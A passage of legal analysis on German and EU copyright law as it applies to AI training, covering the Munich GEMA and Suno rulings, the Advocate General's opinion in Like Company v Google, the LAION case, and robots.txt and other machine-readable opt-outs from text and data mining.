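The judges also relaxed their test for memorisation. In *GEMA v OpenAI* they had described the lyrics as taken over completely. For music, they required only that the parameters had taken over at least part of the work's content, because audio models discard detail by design. They held that the test depends on which part of a work the model takes over, not how much. This makes sense for a recognisable melody, but it moves the test further from the comparison with an MP3, which still contains the whole song.

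On Section 44b, the court again distinguished copies that the analysis requires, such as format conversions and back-ups, from works fixed in the model. It also repeated that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. This is harder to dismiss as a passing remark now that it appears in two judgments.

As a second ground, the judges held that Suno did not have lawful access to the works it copied, because YouTube's users could listen to the songs but the Rolling Cipher exists to stop them from downloading. A higher court could therefore reject Suno's mining defence without ruling on memorisation. This ground would not help GEMA against a developer that found the same works on an open web page. Suno also argued that it complied with the EU's AI Act, but the judges held that this did not excuse copyright infringement.

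In the most unusual part of the ruling, the court took jurisdiction over the training in the United States, under a German rule that lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer together. It then applied American law and rejected Suno's defence of fair use, a flexible exception for certain unlicensed uses. It distinguished two American rulings in favour of AI companies because the training material in those cases had not reappeared in the outputs. It did not decide whether weights are a copy under American law.

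The judges again saw no need for a referral. *KI-Urteil* reported on the day of the judgment that it was not final, and Conventus Law expected Suno to appeal. The ruling shows that the Munich reading was not confined to the nine lyrics in *GEMA v OpenAI*, but it adds no independent judicial support because the same chamber decided both cases.

### The Advocate General's opinion in *Like Company v Google*

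Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, accused Google of training the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the company's articles. It also complained that Gemini had reproduced those articles in its answers between June 2023 and May 2024. For questions about the news, Gemini retrieves current web pages and uses them to write an answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An article can therefore appear in an answer even if Google never used it for training.

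Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026 and advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the two questions about training. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considered them hypothetical because there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. The publisher's claim also rests on a right that covers only "online use" of a press publication, and training is not such a use.

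For completeness, he also gave his view on training. He said that, as a rule, the mining exception permits the free use of protected works to train a language model, but that developers must still respect opt-outs and may not take works from obviously illegal sources or circumvent technical protection (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). His view on this last point is consistent with the Suno judgment.

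Szpunar also concluded that the three-step test did not call for a different reading of the exception. Schrepel (2026) criticised his economic assumptions in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counting 34 premises about markets in the opinion and finding 18 of them unsourced. The central one is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google. Schrepel wrote that no competition authority has found this.

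Szpunar and the Munich judges largely agree on training itself, since the judges also held that the exception covers it in principle. They could still disagree about memorised works. Szpunar treated the trained model separately from the earlier stages, but the press release does not mention memorisation. The words "as a rule" are compatible with the Munich judges' exclusion of memorised works, but do not show that he agrees with it. He also cautioned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional and that he might refine them in future cases.

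At the hearing, Szpunar had suggested that a court might need to consider all the acts leading to an infringement together to determine where the damage occurred. Guadamuz feared that this would let courts treat patterns in the weights as copies merely because of what a developer had copied earlier. In the opinion, however, Szpunar examined training and chatbot answers separately. Guadamuz also co-wrote a study of the case (Bonadio and Guadamuz 2026, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*), which disclosed funding from Google, the defendant.

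Szpunar wanted the Court to concentrate on the answers. In his view, a chatbot may freely report the facts in an article, but the publisher's right is at stake if the chatbot gained access unlawfully or if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably and extensively that the user no longer needs the original. Applied to lyrics, the second condition would be harder to meet than the Munich test, which required only that creative elements remain recognisable. The full text of "Atemlos" could replace a visit to a lyrics site, but 15 words of "Männer" could not. However, Szpunar was interpreting a right that protects publishers' investment, so his threshold does not automatically apply to authors' rights.

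Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has failed to take adequate, credible and effective measures against them. LG München I put more emphasis on OpenAI's control over the models and the training data. A filter that reliably blocked lyrics could therefore matter more under Szpunar's approach, although it would not remove a lyric from the model's weights.

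The judges in Luxembourg began deliberating after the opinion, and on 4 November Cornelißen reported that they had not set a date for the judgment. If they follow Szpunar on admissibility, they will not rule on training or on memorised works. The central problem, which LG München I had trusted the Court to grasp in this case, would then remain unresolved. The Munich Higher Regional Court, which is hearing the appeal in *GEMA v OpenAI*, could still ask the Court directly about memorisation.

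## Opting out of text and data mining, 2021 to 2026

A rights reservation takes a work out of the mining exception, so a company that wants to mine the work needs a licence. LG München I and Szpunar both thought that the exception covers AI training in principle. On that view, a lyricist who has not opted out can neither stop a company from copying a lyric into its training data nor charge it for doing so. If the exception did not cover training at all, developers would need a licence for every protected text, and rightholders would have no need to opt out.

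### What makes a reservation valid

Article 4(3) of the DSM Directive gives machine-readable means only as an example of how to reserve rights, whereas Germany's Section 44b(3) requires them for works online. Recital 18 also requires them for such works, but it counts metadata and a website's terms and conditions as machine-readable means. Section 44b(3) does not mention terms and conditions. For other works, such as a songbook sold only in print, recital 18 allows a reservation by contract or unilateral declaration. Gauci noted in *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* that *Like Company v Google* had brought the question of what counts as an appropriate reservation before the Court of Justice.

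In a robots.txt file, a website operator uses short commands in a fixed format to name a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and list the addresses it may not visit. The crawler's software only has to match the text. Terms and conditions are written for human readers, so software can easily load a sentence that forbids users to harvest content, but has to interpret it before acting on it. If "machine-readable" means only that software can load the text, nearly every notice on the web qualifies and the requirement excludes almost nothing. If it means that software must be able to interpret the text, an opt-out's validity depends on how good the software is, and software has improved a great deal since 2021.

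### The LAION case

Robert Kneschke, a professional photographer, marketed his pictures through a stock photo agency. In the second half of 2021, LAION, a non-profit association for AI research, downloaded one of them from the agency's website, which prohibited automated downloading. LAION was building a free dataset of more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.* LAION used a trained model to check whether each description matched its picture. The dataset contains links to the pictures rather than copies of them, so Kneschke sued over the download.

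The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024 (310 O 227/23). It relied on the research exception, which gives right holders no opt-out, and left open whether Section 44b applied. It suggested, however, that Section 44b would not have helped LAION. The court thought the agency's terms might well count as machine-readable, because language models can process ordinary prose.

The Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, Hamburg's higher regional court, announced on 10 December 2025 in *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025) that it had dismissed Kneschke's appeal (5 U 104/24). It agreed that the research exception applied even though companies could also use the dataset, since none of them had a decisive influence over LAION. The court also applied Section 44b. It treated the agency's reservation as Kneschke's own, since he had used the agency to market his work, but found that the reservation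 was not machine-readable at the time of the download.

According to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), the appeal judges held that software must be able to interpret a notice well enough to exclude the reserved work automatically. They relied on the German legislature's stated aim of letting mining run without human intervention. The agency's notice did not mention text and data mining, so software would have had to work out whether the ban covered mining. The judges assessed the notice by what software could do in 2021, before capable language models were widely available. Open Future doubted that a court would reach the same result for a download in 2025.

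This test fits the purpose of the requirement, but it makes the law hard to predict. The same sentence on a website could be invalid in 2021 and valid in 2025, and neither the photographer nor the developer could tell when it became valid. Courts in other countries have also disagreed. In late 2024 the Amsterdam District Court required a reservation that automated systems can detect and process in practice. In October 2025 the Danish Maritime and Commercial Court accepted a ban on scraping in a website's published data policy. Neither case concerned AI training.

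The Hamburg judges allowed a further appeal because no supreme court had ruled on copyright and AI training, as heise online's *AI Training* reported. The Federal Court of Justice, where the case is now pending, will review the law but not the facts. It may not rule on the opt-out, since the research exception alone would be enough for it to dismiss the claim.

LAION's research status is of limited help to commercial developers, because they have to follow the dataset's links and download the pictures themselves to train on it. Developers need Section 44b to cover those copies, so the opt-out applies.

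### GEMA's own reservation

GEMA obtained its members' authority to opt out in May 2022. It also put a notice on its website, and its 2023 terms for online music required licensees to declare an opt-out as well. On 19 December 2023, it wrote to OpenAI's parent organisation and pointed out the notice.

OpenAI disputed both GEMA's authority to opt out and the notice itself. It also said that each of the nine lyrics came from a page where no robots.txt file barred CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. GEMA answered with screenshots that, it said, showed opt-outs on most of the pages OpenAI had named. GEMA argued that OpenAI had to prove, for every source of every lyric, that no valid reservation applied. OpenAI argued that it only had to show it had respected robots.txt, and called a full list of sources an unreasonable demand.

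LG München I never decided whether GEMA had validly opted out. It mentioned the screenshots only when it rejected OpenAI's argument that the right holders had consented. The court's reasoning on the exception does not depend on a reservation of rights, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement Of Song Lyrics 'Memorised' By ChatGPT* (2025) suggested that the judgment undermines reliance on the exception "particularly where rightsholders have reserved rights". A reservation withdraws a permission, and the court found that the law had never permitted the copies in the weights. Those copies would therefore have infringed copyright even if GEMA had never opted out.

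The reservation would matter for the copies in OpenAI's training dataset, but GEMA did not sue over those copies and would probably have struggled if it had. The Hamburg judges looked at the notice as it stood at the time of the download, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, nine months before GEMA's letter. A crawler that collects "Bochum" from a lyrics site also does not need to visit GEMA's website, where the notice appears.

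### One lyric on fifty websites

Suppose a lyricist licenses a text to 50 websites on condition that each of them opts out. Forty-five add the right lines to robots.txt and five forget. A crawler that obeys every robots.txt file will still copy the full lyric from those five. The 45 opt-outs reduce the number of duplicates, which makes memorisation less likely, but all 50 sites would have to opt out correctly to keep the lyric out of the dataset. If each site independently had a 90 percent chance of getting its opt-out right, the chance that all of them did would be about 0.5 percent.

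It is unclear whether the five copies are lawful. Article 4(3) refers to works that their right holders have reserved, which suggests that one valid reservation protects the lyric everywhere. The requirement that a reservation be machine-readable suggests the opposite, because software visiting one of the five sites cannot detect a notice on another site. A court applying the Hamburg test would probably find the five copies lawful. The lyricist could then sue the five websites for breach of contract but would have no claim against the developer for the copies in the dataset. If the trained model recites the lyric, the Munich reasoning applies regardless of where the text came from.

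Sites that copied the lyric without a licence make the problem worse, since their operators have little reason to opt out on a rightsholder's behalf. Szpunar would bar developers from using obviously illegal sources. That would exclude a notorious pirate site, but perhaps not a fan page with the words of one song.

In Munich, GEMA, which has an interest in selling licences, argued that robots.txt blocks directories and addresses, not individual works, and cannot express licence terms. It also argued that authors must know about a planned use to opt out of it, whereas OpenAI treated its training data as a trade secret. OpenAI replied that robots.txt is the accepted market standard and that a collecting society has to supervise its licensees. It is reasonable to expect GEMA to supervise licensed sites, but this does not help with unlicensed copies, and few authors could supervise licensees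 on their own.

### The Advocate General and the AI Act

According to Cornelißen, Szpunar accepted robots.txt as a common way to opt out. He also expressly named Google-Extended, a robots.txt entry that lets operators refuse the use of their pages for training Google's Gemini models. In his view, even a reservation in terms of use can be enough if current crawlers reliably interpret it. This is close to the Hamburg test and shares its uncertainty about dates. The remarks are in the part of the opinion on hypothetical questions, so the Court of Justice may not take them up.

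Schrepel pointed to a passage in which Szpunar acknowledged that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a site that opts out by blocking them may suffer in search results. Google-Extended reduces this problem for training because it lets a site restrict how Google uses its pages without blocking the crawler.

For authors who want to check whether developers respect their opt-outs, Szpunar referred to the EU's AI Act. Article 53 obliges providers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3), including with state-of-the-art technology. This could strengthen reservations written in ordinary language, because a company whose models can summarise a contract will find it hard to argue that its crawler cannot recognise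 a one-sentence ban on mining.

Providers must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. The summary need not list individual works, so a lyricist might learn from it that a developer used Common Crawl, but not whether the developer had copied a particular song from one of the five carelessly run websites.

### Rival standards and a shared signal

By the end of 2025, right holders could choose among several technical standards for opting out, including Cloudflare's content signals, the Really Simple Licensing protocol and the TDM Reservation Protocol. Open Future reported that each has its own vocabulary. The European Commission was consulting on which protocols providers would have to respect under the AI Act. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, was trying to agree on common terms, but its draft contained only two terms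 and neither was close to consensus. Paul Keller, who wrote the Open Future analysis, is one of the draft's editors.

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each said that they would honour a single robots.txt instruction that applies only to AI training, according to Kessler's *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* (2026). The same day, an Anthropic engineer told an IETF mailing list that the company had started to build support for it. An Internet-Draft, which is a proposal and not an adopted standard, defines one name for the instruction, so site operators no longer have to list each company's crawler (specification.website, *robots.txt for AI crawlers*). Like Google-Extended, the instruction governs the use of content, not access to the site (TechRadar, *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*).

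The companies have different timetables, and Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, stressed that publishers still depend on the companies' goodwill. That is too pessimistic for the EU, where a valid reservation binds a company even if it never promised to respect it. A company that has publicly promised to read the signal can also hardly deny that the signal is machine-readable.

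Right holders can lose existing protection when standards change. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Microsoft will stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027. Sites that rely on these tags will need another way to opt out. Rijo reported that Google will apply the new signal to the pages Gemini retrieves for its answers, whereas Cornelißen wrote that it covers only training.

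Large publishers already use robots.txt heavily. *robots.txt as strategic intent*, by FT Strategies, the consulting arm of the Financial Times, found that 60 of 70 publishers restricted at least one AI crawler. Thirty-nine fully blocked GPTBot, but only 16 blocked the crawler for OpenAI's search service, so many seem to want to stay visible in AI search while refusing training. Publishers can make that choice because they control their own websites, but a lyricist whose words appear on other people's websites has no control over those sites' robots.txt files. The shared signal does not change that, since every host still needs its own robots.txt.

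### The economic case for standardised opt-outs

In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief for the Lisbon Council think tank, Biga (2026) defended the opt-out on economic grounds. Meta, which trains its own language models, paid for the research. Biga argued that if developers needed prior permission for every text, so many owners could refuse that large datasets would be impossible to assemble. An opt-out avoids most negotiations over permission if reservations are standardised and machine-readable, so that neither side has to guess whether a reservation is valid.

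The brief estimates that an unrestricted mining exception would add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035. An opt-out system would preserve €942 billion of this compared with a licensing requirement, and the remaining €258 billion would be lost because right holders could refuse. These figures assume that a licensing requirement would slow AI development substantially. A collecting society can license a large repertoire in a single contract, which would avoid many of the negotiations that Biga worried about, so the gap between an opt-out system and a licensing requirement could be much smaller for music than for the web as a whole.

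Biga also wrote that the opt-out lets right holders keep control over their work. This is true of a newspaper with its own website, but much less so of a lyric that appears on fifty websites. Clearer signals would settle whether each site's reservation is valid, but they would not help where a site has no reservation. To cover those sites, right holders would need a public register of reserved works that developers could compare with their datasets before training. Developers already compare texts to remove duplicates, so the idea is plausible, but someone would have to run the register and resolve disputes about who owns which song.
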